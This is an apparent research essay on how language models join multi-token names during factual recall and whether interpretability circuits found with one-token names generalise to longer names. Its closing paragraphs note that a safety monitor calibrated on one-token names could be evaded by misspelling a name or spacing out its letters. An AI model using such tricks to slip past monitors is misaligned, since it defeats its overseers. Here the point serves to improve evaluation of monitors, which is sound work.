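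A version of this design for factual recall could go as follows.

1. Choose a model with public training data, such as Pythia, and pair one-token names with two-token and three-token names of the same type (cities with cities, for example). Match them on how often they occur in that data and on how confident the model is in the correct answer.
2. Put every name into the same sentence, so that the token after it never changes, and begin each prompt with the same few words so that no subject comes first.
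3. Corrupt the subject by replacing it with another name of the same number of tokens. Repeat the experiment with noise to see how much that matters.
4. At the last subject token and at the token after it, compute the indirect effect as a share of the total effect. Compare the shares for names of one, two and three tokens, with confidence intervals.

If Choe and colleagues' account is right, the share at the next token should be largest for one-token names and fall as names get longer, even in matched pairs. If frequency is the cause, the difference should disappear in matched pairs, and the share should vary with frequency among one-token names. If noise is the cause, the difference should appear only in runs with noise. If the next token gets access to the name earlier, blocking its attention to the subject in the first few layers should remove the difference.

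Matching cities on frequency will never be perfect, because two cities differ in other ways too. One alternative is to compare the same name in two models. About 19,000 of the first names in Nayeem and Rafiei's study are a single token for some tokenizers and several for others, but then the models differ. Another is to keep the same model and name and force a different split into tokens, though that split will rarely have appeared in training.

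## Do facts survive when the same name is split differently?

Even matched pairs such as those of Nayeem and Rafiei compare different names. Another approach keeps the name and changes only its split. "France" is usually a single token, but the six tokens `F`, `r`, `a`, `n`, `c`, `e` spell the same text. The fact, its popularity and the wording of the question stay the same, so if the model now gets the answer wrong, fame and frequency can't explain it.

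*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) points out in a related context that a model is trained on only one split of each word. This limits the design, because any other split is unfamiliar as well as different. If facts survive an unfamiliar split, the model doesn't need to have been trained on that exact sequence of tokens to identify the name. If they don't, we can't conclude that names with several tokens are harder in general, because the model is already familiar with the usual split of a name like "Space Needle".

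### Re-splitting whole questions

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this on 20 benchmarks with the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They gave each model text split the usual way, text split into single characters, and text with each token randomly cut into smaller vocabulary entries.

The random split has to choose fairly among all the possibilities, which their algorithm does by counting. Let W(i) be the number of ways to split the rest of a token from character i onwards, with W = 1 at the end of the token. Then

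W(i) = Σ W(j)

where the sum runs over every j for which the characters from i to j form a vocabulary entry. The algorithm starts at the beginning of the token and picks each next piece with probability W(j) / W(i). When we multiply these probabilities along a complete split, everything cancels except 1 / W(0), so every split is equally likely. Suppose the vocabulary contains `Rio` and all of its parts. There are four splits (`Rio`, `Ri` + `o`, `R` + `io` and `R` + `i` + `o`), and each comes up a quarter of the time. As published, the algorithm thus leaves some short tokens whole. It also works on one token at a time, so it can cut `Need` and `le` further but can never produce `Needle`.

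Three of the benchmarks mainly test stored knowledge. WikidataQA, in which the model completes factual statements, most resembles the prompts in recall studies.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, usual split | Change, random split | Change, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikidataQA | Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.2% | −7.6 points | −9.0 points |
| WikidataQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | −12.4 | −18.0 |
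| WikidataQA | OLMo-2-7B | 73.2% | −28.8 | −32.2 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.0% | −1.0 | −3.8 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% | −9.8 | −13.6 |
| TriviaQA | OLMo-2-7B | 70.0% | −22.2 | −34.8 |
| JeopardyQA | Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.4% | −5.6 | −8.0 |
| JeopardyQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | −2.2 | −10.2 |
| JeopardyQA | OLMo-2-7B | 42.6% | −21.6 | −24.2 |

When the text was split into single characters, Qwen still completed 72.2% of the WikidataQA statements correctly, so it recalled most of the facts it otherwise could. OLMo lost nearly half of its accuracy.

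When questions were split into single characters, all three models lost a larger share of their accuracy on WikidataQA than on the average short-answer benchmark. Qwen kept 89% of its usual accuracy on WikidataQA and 93% on average, Llama kept 77% and 83%, and OLMo kept 56% and 65%. One possible reason is the length of the answers. Zheng and colleagues noticed that the models answer in normal tokens even when the question is in pieces, and they suspect that a model benefits from reading its own normal text as it continues. An answer of one or two words gives it almost no such text.

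Benchmarks that supply a passage don't settle much about whether recall itself is to blame. Qwen lost nothing with single characters on DROP, where the passage contains the information, and Llama lost 5 points. These small losses suggest that recall is the problem, but Llama lost 17.2 points on BoolQ, which also supplies a passage.

### Why some models lose more

Zheng and colleagues found that the three models rank in the same order by accuracy on normal text and by the share of that accuracy they keep. They take this as a sign that stronger models are generally more robust. But three models is a small sample, and TriviaQA doesn't fit the pattern, since Llama was more accurate than Qwen on normal text and lost far more.

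Within a family of models, size seems to be part of the explanation. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave several models science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark split into single characters. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 24.5 points, the 3-billion model 6.7 and the 7-billion model 2.3. Gemma 2 lost 33.7 points with 2 billion parameters and 3.5 with 9 billion. But Mistral-7B, the same size as the largest of these Qwen models, lost 58.4 points. Yang and colleagues could not find an architectural feature that explains such gaps between families.

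Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test on six benchmarks in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its accuracy, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. Gemma was the most accurate with normal tokenization, but it lost more than Qwen when text was split into single characters (20.9% compared with 16.1%), another reason to doubt that accuracy alone predicts robustness. They also found that short-answer questions were more sensitive to the splits than multiple-choice questions, the opposite of the earlier result.

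Among the English science questions, those that the tokenizer normally cuts into more tokens per word were more likely to fail after a random re-split, even after allowing for whether the model could answer them with the normal split. Questions full of rare words and names would be in that group, although rare words could also make a question more likely to fail for other reasons.

Finer splits generally hurt more, but longer input isn't the main reason. When Ghosh and Jyothi used only random splits within 5% of the usual number of tokens, most of the loss remained, so the positions of the cuts matter. They tested this on multiple-choice science questions, not factual recall.

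Having fewer tokens doesn't always help either. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) studied how models match names written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, with the same names in Latin letters. Automatically converting the Devanagari names to Latin letters cut their average length in Qwen from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but did not reliably improve matching. Matching did improve with the Latin spellings people use, which the automatic conversion produced for less than 5% of names. Conversion changes the spelling as well as the split, so this doesn't test joining alone, but it shows that a name can have few tokens and still be unfamiliar to the model.

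### Recognising a word and writing an answer

Much of this robustness comes from instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues split prompts into single characters and gave them to base models, which are trained only to continue text. The answers were mostly nonsense. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". The same models became far more fluent after instruction tuning, and most of the improvement came in its first stage, when a model learns from examples of requests and good responses.

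The base models did recognise the words, however. Asked to repeat a word given in single characters, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was right 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Both were close to chance (48.2% and 55.8%) at telling which of two words was misspelled and which was only split unusually. Zheng and colleagues propose that both versions process a re-split word as a misspelling of the right word. In their view, the base model then imitates the misspellings, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

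Their training experiments fit this. After instruction tuning, a small Llama model stayed fluent when a template separated the request from the response, even one as simple as "Question" and "Answer". Without a template, the share of correctly spelled words fell from 0.79 to 0.07.

Many studies of recall give a base model an unfinished sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". If the researcher splits the name into different tokens and the model stops writing "Seattle", the model may still have identified the tower and found the city, but then continued in the broken style of the prompt. The drop in accuracy would then be weak evidence about how the model joins the tokens of a name.

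### Rebuilding words from single letters

Yang and colleagues looked inside three instruction-tuned models to see how they cope with single characters. At each layer, they compared the state at every character with the model's input embeddings, much as Kaplan and colleagues had done for words split in two, and collected the five closest vocabulary entries. Their word recovery score is the share of the prompt's normal tokens that turn up in this collection:

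R(l) = (normal tokens found at layer l) / (different normal tokens in the prompt)

The table gives the highest score in any layer for ARC-Easy.

| Model | Accuracy, usual split | Change, single characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 | 69.9% |

The score counts a word as found even if it appears at the wrong place in the prompt. Counting a word only at its own characters lowered the scores slightly and left the pattern the same. Random splits gave similar curves across the layers.

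But the highest score doesn't predict accuracy well. Qwen recovered the fewest words yet lost the least accuracy, while Llama recovered more and lost about 40% of its accuracy. When a model recovers the words seems to matter more. Gemma recovers most words in its early layers. Llama recovers only about a quarter of them early and most of the rest in the middle and late layers, which may be too late to use them. Timing doesn't completely explain Qwen's result, though. Qwen may represent some words in a form that doesn't resemble their input embeddings, which this method would miss.

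To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. For each normal token t, they took the vector w that the output layer uses for t and subtracted the part of the state pointing in that direction, at each of the token's characters:

h ← h − (h · w) w

They did this from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy fell substantially in all three models when they started in the early layers, where words first become readable, but changed little when they started in later layers. In Llama, removing the early quarter of the words caused most of the drop. So something in these directions matters in the early layers but not later, as we'd expect if the model rebuilds words and then uses them.

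I consider this good but not conclusive evidence. The formula removes exactly the intended part only if w has length 1. Yang and colleagues also don't report a control that removes the vector of an unrelated word, so some of the damage could come from disturbing the early layers at every character of the prompt.

They then tested how the model combines the letters by blocking attention among characters of the same normal token. Blocking it from the early layers onward cut accuracy sharply, while blocking it only from later layers onward reduced it much less. Blocking it in just the first five layers also lowered the recovery scores. This agrees with the patching experiments on two-token words, in which early attention carried information about the first fragment to the last one.

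Longer tokens were harder to rebuild, especially for Qwen, whose score fell from 0.86 for tokens of two characters to 0.39 for tokens of five or more. Names are often long, but the method can't follow a name that normally spans several tokens, because it looks only for vocabulary entries. If "Space Needle" were split into single letters, the method could find `Space`, `Need` and `le`, but it couldn't show whether the model then represented the tower.

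### The capital of France, in letters

The experiment closest to factual recall is a single example. Yang and colleagues asked a model, which they don't name, for the capital of France with the prompt split into single characters, and it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When they blocked attention among the six letters of "France" and left the rest of the prompt alone, the probability of "Paris" fell to 0.18. The next most likely answers were "Rome" at 0.17, "Berlin" at 0.12 and "Madrid" at 0.07.

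The model still predicted cities, most of them capitals, so it was still using the rest of the question, but it had mostly lost the information about which country was meant. This matches the account of Geva and colleagues, in which information about the relation and information about the subject reach the final position separately. Later positions could still attend directly to each letter of "France", but this was not enough to restore the answer. So for this prompt, the letters had to be combined at the name's own positions.

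One prompt can't show how common this is, and the other tests used multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, whose answers seldom depend on a single name.

### Splitting only the name

None of the benchmark scores isolates the effect of splitting the name differently. Zheng and colleagues re-split the whole question, including "is the capital of", so a wrong answer could come from the model failing to read the relation. Even small changes outside the subject can matter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B on one benchmark changed by 11.7 points depending only on whether the answer letter in a multiple-choice question shared a token with the space before it.

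Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, re-split less of the prompt. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten worked examples in normal tokens and re-split only the final question, adding about three cuts for every original token. The model lost 1.2 to 5.2 points on six general benchmarks. On ARC-Easy it lost 4.4, whereas Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.6 with Zheng and colleagues' random re-splitting. The prompts and splitting methods differ, so I wouldn't read much into the exact gap, but the normal text around the question may have helped.

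In their test on capital cities, Kaplan and colleagues split only the name, and Llama-2-7b lost only 7 points. But they split it into two pieces, a milder change than splitting it into six letters. For names that are normally one token, Busigin and Pinter's canonicity, which an early-layer probe can predict, could show which re-split versions the model had failed to join. However, they compared canonicity with next-token predictions in general, not with factual recall.

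Accuracy also doesn't show where the model read the fact. Qwen might join the letters of a name at the last letter and look up the facts there, as in the standard account. Or it might join them poorly there, and the next few words might attend to the letters and finish joining them. The answer could be right in both cases, but a circuit found with the normal split would describe only the first.

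## Do circuits found with one-token names hold for longer names?

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. To find one, they usually compare the model's internal vectors on two prompts, position by position, which only makes sense if the prompts have the same number of tokens and each position has the same role in both. The easiest way to ensure this is to use one-token names. The resulting circuit has no step for joining fragments of a name, because the prompts contained none to join, and it may depend on properties that only one-token names have.

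### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

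Their circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Counting layers from zero, its main steps are:

1. At the second `John`, duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 attend to the first `John` and signal that it has occurred before. Induction heads in layers 5 and 6 do the same job indirectly. They attend to `went`, the token after the first `John`, where previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 have left information about `John`.
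2. At the final position, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read this signal from the second `John` (S stands for subject). They reduce the attention that later heads pay to either mention of him.
3. Name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to the remaining name, `Mary`, and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads were enough by replacing every other head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. They used averages because setting the outputs to zero gave noisy results. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the presence of a name at a certain position, but not which name it is. With only the circuit working normally, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's.

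An average like this works only if the tokens of every sentence line up. Wang and colleagues therefore filled their 15 templates with only one-token words, including 100 English first names. They also averaged each template separately, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. A name with an extra token would cause the same mismatch within a template.

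### The same sentence with a three-token name

Suppose the person giving the drink is called Ottoline, and the tokenizer splits her name into `Ott`, `ol` and `ine` (a made-up split). The prompt grows from 14 tokens to 18.

| Position | Prompt with "John" | Prompt with "Ottoline" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `Mary` | `Mary` |
| 4 | `John`, first mention | `Ott` |
| 5 | `went` | `ol` |
| 6 | `to` | `ine` |
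| 7 | `the` | `went` |
| 10 | `John`, second mention | `store` |
| 12 | `a` | `Ott` |
| 14 | `to`, where the model predicts the answer | `ine` |
| 18 | No token | `to`, where the model predicts the answer |

Only the first three positions correspond between the two prompts. Copying the vector at position 10 from one prompt to the other would replace the vector for `store` with the vector for the second mention of John.

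We could match tokens by role instead, and copy from `went` at position 5 to `went` at position 7. That works outside the name, but inside it we have one vector for `John` and three places to put it. The last fragment is a reasonable choice, since the last subject token matters most in many studies of factual recall, but choosing it assumes what the experiment should test.

The two prompts also need different computations. The embedding of `John` already identifies the name, but for Ottoline, attention has to bring information from `Ott` and `ol` to `ine`, and the MLPs have to combine it. In GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 0 probably helps with the attention step, since Kamoda and colleagues found that it favours earlier tokens that belong with the current one. That head isn't among the circuit's 26 heads. The circuit does include head 1 of the same layer as a duplicate-token head, consistent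 with Kamoda and colleagues' finding that it favours earlier copies of the same token.

Running Wang and colleagues' test on Ottoline would replace head 7's output with an average, so `ine` would receive little or no information about `Ott` from that head. The circuit might then fail even if the S-inhibition and name-mover heads treat long and short names the same way. A low score would show that the circuit is incomplete for long names, but not that the later steps work differently for them.

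Longer names also make the circuit's steps ambiguous. In Wang and colleagues' data, every name is one token, so a repeated name token always means a repeated name. In "When Caroline and Ottoline went to the store, Ottoline gave a drink to", the names might be split into `Car`, `ol`, `ine` and `Ott`, `ol`, `ine`. At the second "Ottoline", `ol` and `ine` would then match tokens in both earlier names, and only `Ott` would identify which name is repeated. Heads in layer 0 read only embeddings, so a duplicate-token head there can only match single tokens. Wang and colleagues found that both main duplicate-token heads attend strongly to earlier copies of a token in random sequences, so these heads probably respond to repeated tokens whether or not the tokens are names.

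The model may still get the right answer. The match on `Ott` could be enough, or a later head could compare whole names once the model has joined their tokens. Experiments on one-token names can't distinguish these two mechanisms.

Copying the answer raises a similar problem. Wang and colleagues took the vector at each name after the first MLP layer, passed it through a name-mover head's weights, and found the same name among the five most likely outputs in more than 95% of cases for all three name-mover heads. But if the answer is Ottoline, the next token should be `Ott`, and a head that attended to `ine` and copied it would produce the wrong fragment. The head has to attend to `Ott`, or carry the whole name in a form from which the model can write its beginning. Feucht and colleagues found heads in larger models that attend to the last token of a name and help write out the rest, so the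 second option is possible, but it is a different operation from the token copying that Wang and colleagues measured.

Position matters as well. Wang and colleagues changed separately what the S-inhibition heads signalled about the repeated token and about its position. The resulting logit difference was roughly

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

where each variable is 1 when the signal is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. The token variable can also be 0, for an unrelated name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the weight of the token signal. Wang and colleagues expect that it mostly encodes the distance between the two mentions, because adding words at the start of the sentence left the result unchanged. In the example, that distance rises from six tokens to eight. A change of two tokens is probably harmless, since the templates already differ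 in this distance. It is less clear what the later heads would do with three repeated fragments, each with a signal of its own.

### How averages hide the difference

Adding a few long names to the dataset won't show whether a circuit handles them if the researchers report only averages. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts use one-token names, and the full model has the same average logit difference on both groups. A circuit reproduces 95% of that difference on the one-token names and 30% on the other ten. Although this circuit mostly fails on long names, its average is 88.5%, about the same as the score of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

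Averaging can also hide a joining head while researchers are looking for the circuit. If a tenth of the names are long, and switching off the head lowers the logit difference by 1 on those names and has no effect on the short ones, its average effect is 0.1. A method that keeps only heads whose average effect exceeds some threshold may drop it.

Causal-tracing plots have a version of this problem. They often average the effects at the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, but a one-token subject is both first and last and has no middle. Two-token subjects have no middle either, so the three averages come from different sets of names. Suppose restoring the last subject token recovers 20 points of probability for every name, and restoring the first token of a longer name recovers 2. If a fifth of the subjects are one token long and the plot counts them in both groups, the average for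 first tokens is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6

which makes early fragments look almost three times as important as they are. If the plot counts one-token subjects only as last tokens, the 2 stays correct, but the last-token average then mixes names that needed joining with names that didn't. We can't interpret a small effect at the first subject token without knowing which rule the plot follows. A separate plot for each name length avoids the question, and Choe and colleagues' tracing of one-token subjects gives a reason to make one, since it also showed a larger effect at the token after the subject.

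Automated methods for finding circuits often combine scores across positions too. They score each connection between two components, called an edge, add up its scores over all positions in the prompt, and then keep or drop it at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two resulting errors. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total score near zero. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

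They measured both errors on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by comparing rankings of the edges with and without each error. For cancellation, 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% changed, compared with 3.9% when they applied one method to different samples of the data. For overestimation, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. Long names could make overestimation worse, because each extra fragment adds another position to the sum.

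### Separate edges for each position

Haklay and colleagues' remedy is to give every edge a separate score at every position. They estimate the effect of an edge from component u to component v with a formula from earlier work:

g(e) ≈ (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

Here z_u is the output of u on the original prompt, z*_u is its output on a changed prompt, and ∇_v M is the gradient of the performance measure M with respect to the input of v. The gradient is the rate at which M changes with that input, so the product estimates how much patching the edge would change M. This avoids running the model separately for each edge.

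This formula covers edges that stay at one position. Attention also moves information between positions, so Haklay and colleagues add edges for that. For each pair of positions, they recompute an attention head's output with a single query, key or value replaced, then multiply the change in output by the gradient at that output. This gives an average of about 590,000 edges for an indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 small and about 26 million in Llama-3-8B.

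Separate positions bring back the alignment problem, because position 5 isn't comparable across prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, an ordered list of roles such as "first name", "action" and "second mention". Each role covers a span of neighbouring tokens, and the span can be longer in one prompt than in another. The score of an edge between two roles is

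g_S(e) = average over prompts of [ Σ g(e′) ]

where the sum runs over all the token-level edges e′ that connect the two spans. In the Ottoline example, an edge from the first mention to the second combines nine token-level edges, from each of three fragments to each of three others. With John it is a single edge. To test the finished circuit, they turn each role-level edge back into all of its token-level edges.

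The researchers compared circuits by size and by faithfulness, measured both as the circuit's performance as a fraction of the full model's and as how often the two give the same most likely next token. On a task about years in GPT-2 small, the position-specific circuits were about as faithful as the older kind but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Circuits built with schemas were also highly faithful at much smaller sizes on the indirect-object task in both models, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. Schemas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as human ones when the researchers also told it which tokens most influenced the answer.

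This is a good solution to the alignment problem, but the paper doesn't test it on names of different lengths. The indirect-object prompts come from Wang and colleagues' dataset, which uses one-token names. The gender-bias prompts use 32 one-token professions, and the prompts about years all have the same number of tokens. Only other phrases, such as "went to the store", vary in length.

Schemas also have two weaknesses for long names. Summing scores within a span can again make them cancel, for example when a head helps at `Ott` and hurts at `ine`. And if the whole name is one span, all attention among its fragments becomes an edge from the name to itself, so a reader of the circuit can't see how the model joins them. Giving the earlier fragments and the last fragment separate roles could avoid this second problem. The role for earlier fragments would be empty for one-token names, but Haklay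 and colleagues do allow empty spans.

The task about years shows that splitting text into tokens differently can remove the behaviour. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model should continue with a later year. GPT-2 small got every prompt right. Llama-3-8B got none right, because its tokenizer splits four-digit years into a three-digit token and a single digit. Its training data presumably never had `17` followed by another two-digit token, so the model produces blank space. Llama therefore has no circuit for this task to compare with GPT-2's.

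### Starting from the joined name

A researcher could also deliberately leave the joining out of the circuit, starting with the joined vector at the name's last token and describing only what later layers do with it. This would fit Nanda and colleagues' advice to treat the early layers as a black box. If the model turns "Ottoline" into a vector that works like the one for `John`, a circuit found with one-token names should apply to both names from that layer on.

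Some evidence supports the idea that circuits found with one-token names hold for longer names. Llama-2-7b predicted text almost as well when joined vectors replaced words split into several tokens, and later attention heads in Pythia 2.8B could read an athlete's sport from the end of the name.

But the approach works only if the model finishes joining the name before the rest of the circuit starts, and if later layers read only the joined vector. The indirect-object circuit meets neither condition. Its duplicate-token heads start in layer 0, before the model has joined anything. In the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, joining a three-token word took more layers than GPT-2 small has. GPT-2 small may join names faster, but the circuit's early heads probably still run while it is joining them. The task also requires the model to write the name out, and He and colleagues found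 that Qwen3-8B does this by going back to the name's own tokens in late layers.

Circuits for recalling facts about a name are therefore better candidates for this approach than circuits that compare or copy names. A researcher can check a particular case by replacing the vector at a one-token name, at a chosen layer, with the vector from the last token of a long name of the same kind in an otherwise identical sentence. This keeps the prompts aligned. If the later layers produce the right answer for the long name about as often as they do with vectors from other one-token names, the black box is justified from that layer on, for that task.

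### When different circuits do the same thing

If researchers found a separate circuit for three-token names, its edges would probably differ from those of the one-token circuit, but that alone wouldn't show that the model uses a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different edges imply different mechanisms, using words of different frequency in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

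The models had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The task doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the same rule works for common and rare words. Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pile, Pythia's training text, and matched the bands for word length. They used the automated method ACDC to extract three circuits for each model and band, and three more from a mixture of the bands, for a total of 75. ACDC removes an edge when doing so changes the model's output by less than a set amount.

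The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were consistently larger. But edges found in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal vectors between bands also worked, and repeated extractions from the same band gave different edges too. Makou and colleagues conclude that the method finds one of many equivalent circuits each time, and call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

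Their tests can detect real differences. They trained small models on a task in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from memory". In six of these models, separate groups of components handled the two rules, and the tests found differences in both structure and function. A smaller replication with subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models matched the result from the copying task.

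To compare circuits for short and long names, then, we should run each circuit on both kinds of prompt. Write F(C, X) for the performance of circuit C on prompts X. The useful quantity is

transfer = F(circuit from short names, long names) / F(circuit from long names, long names)

together with the same ratio in the other direction. If the circuits differ only by a joining step, we'd expect the long-name circuit to work on short names, where the extra edges have little to do, and the short-name circuit to fail on long names until we add the joining edges. If the later steps also differ, adding the joining edges won't be enough.

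When testing a circuit, some studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if any of its edges is in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit found with short names could therefore seem to handle long names because the test kept edges that the circuit leaves out.

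Their result makes one explanation for a difference less likely. One-token names tend to be more common than longer ones, so a long-name circuit might differ because its names are rarer. In the copying task, rarity changed which edges the method found, but not the computation in any way the tests could detect. (They could miss advantages below about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model.)

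The result doesn't show that name length is equally harmless. Makou and colleagues deliberately excluded fragments, so every word in the copying task was one token long. They also followed common practice in applying each edge at all positions together, and state that they didn't test for specialization by position. A rare one-token word needs the same steps as a common one, but a split name needs an extra step at particular positions.

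The opposite mistake is also possible, because two circuits can share nearly all their parts while one gives a misleading picture of the model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran Wang and colleagues' circuit on prompts that repeat both names. One version puts the sentence "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift. A rule that removes repeated names should fail here. The full model did somewhat worse than on the original prompts, but the circuit did better than the full model, with a logit difference 1.29 times as large. When Mary appeared three times, the ratio was 2.59.

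Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which switches off everything outside the circuit. The circuit includes a path from the second `John` to the duplicate-token heads but none from the second `Mary`, so only the repetition that leads to the right answer was left. When they searched for new circuits on the changed sentences, they found the same 26 heads. The original edges made up 92% of the new circuit when Mary appeared twice and 85% when she appeared three times. The few added edges, which come from the extra mentions of Mary, brought the circuit's logit difference much closer to the full model's, down to about 77% of it in both cases.

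A long name also adds tokens, and the original circuit has no paths from them. Its score on long names could therefore be too low, because the test disables the joining of the name's tokens, or too high, because the test removes a source of confusion such as the shared `ine` in "Caroline" and "Ottoline". A high score or a large overlap would not by itself show that the circuit describes what the model does.

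### Claims from one-token data

On sentences from 15 templates with one-token first names, the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit reproduce 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues also tested several of these heads on random tokens and in other ways, so it is reasonable to say that the model has heads that detect repetition and heads that copy names. The data don't show that the circuit is how GPT-2 small keeps track of people in a sentence. That claim needs tests on longer names like Ottoline, with separate results for each length and the heads that join fragments left switched on.

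The gap matters more in a safety argument, which often depends on a model not doing something. Suppose a developer uses compounds with one-token names to find the heads that recall facts about chemical compounds, disables those heads, and argues that the model can no longer provide information about a dangerous compound. The names of such compounds are often long and rare, so the tokenizer will probably split them. The one-token experiments don't show whether the model uses the same heads for those names, or whether other heads can recall the facts from the pieces of a split name.

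Even one-token data gives little evidence that no other route exists. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and in the worst case the two differed by 87% of the original logit difference. A developer who disables a circuit therefore has to test the behaviour directly, on the names that matter for the argument.

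Monitoring has a similar weakness. A monitor might read a head's output at the last token of a name to detect when a model is dealing with a certain person. If its designers calibrated it on one-token names, its error rate applies only to those names. Someone trying to avoid detection could also misspell the name or put spaces between its letters. The experiments with unusual splits showed that some models still recognise many words written this way, but the vector at the monitored position may be quite different. The designers would need to measure the error rate on split names and altered spellings before relying on the monitor for them.
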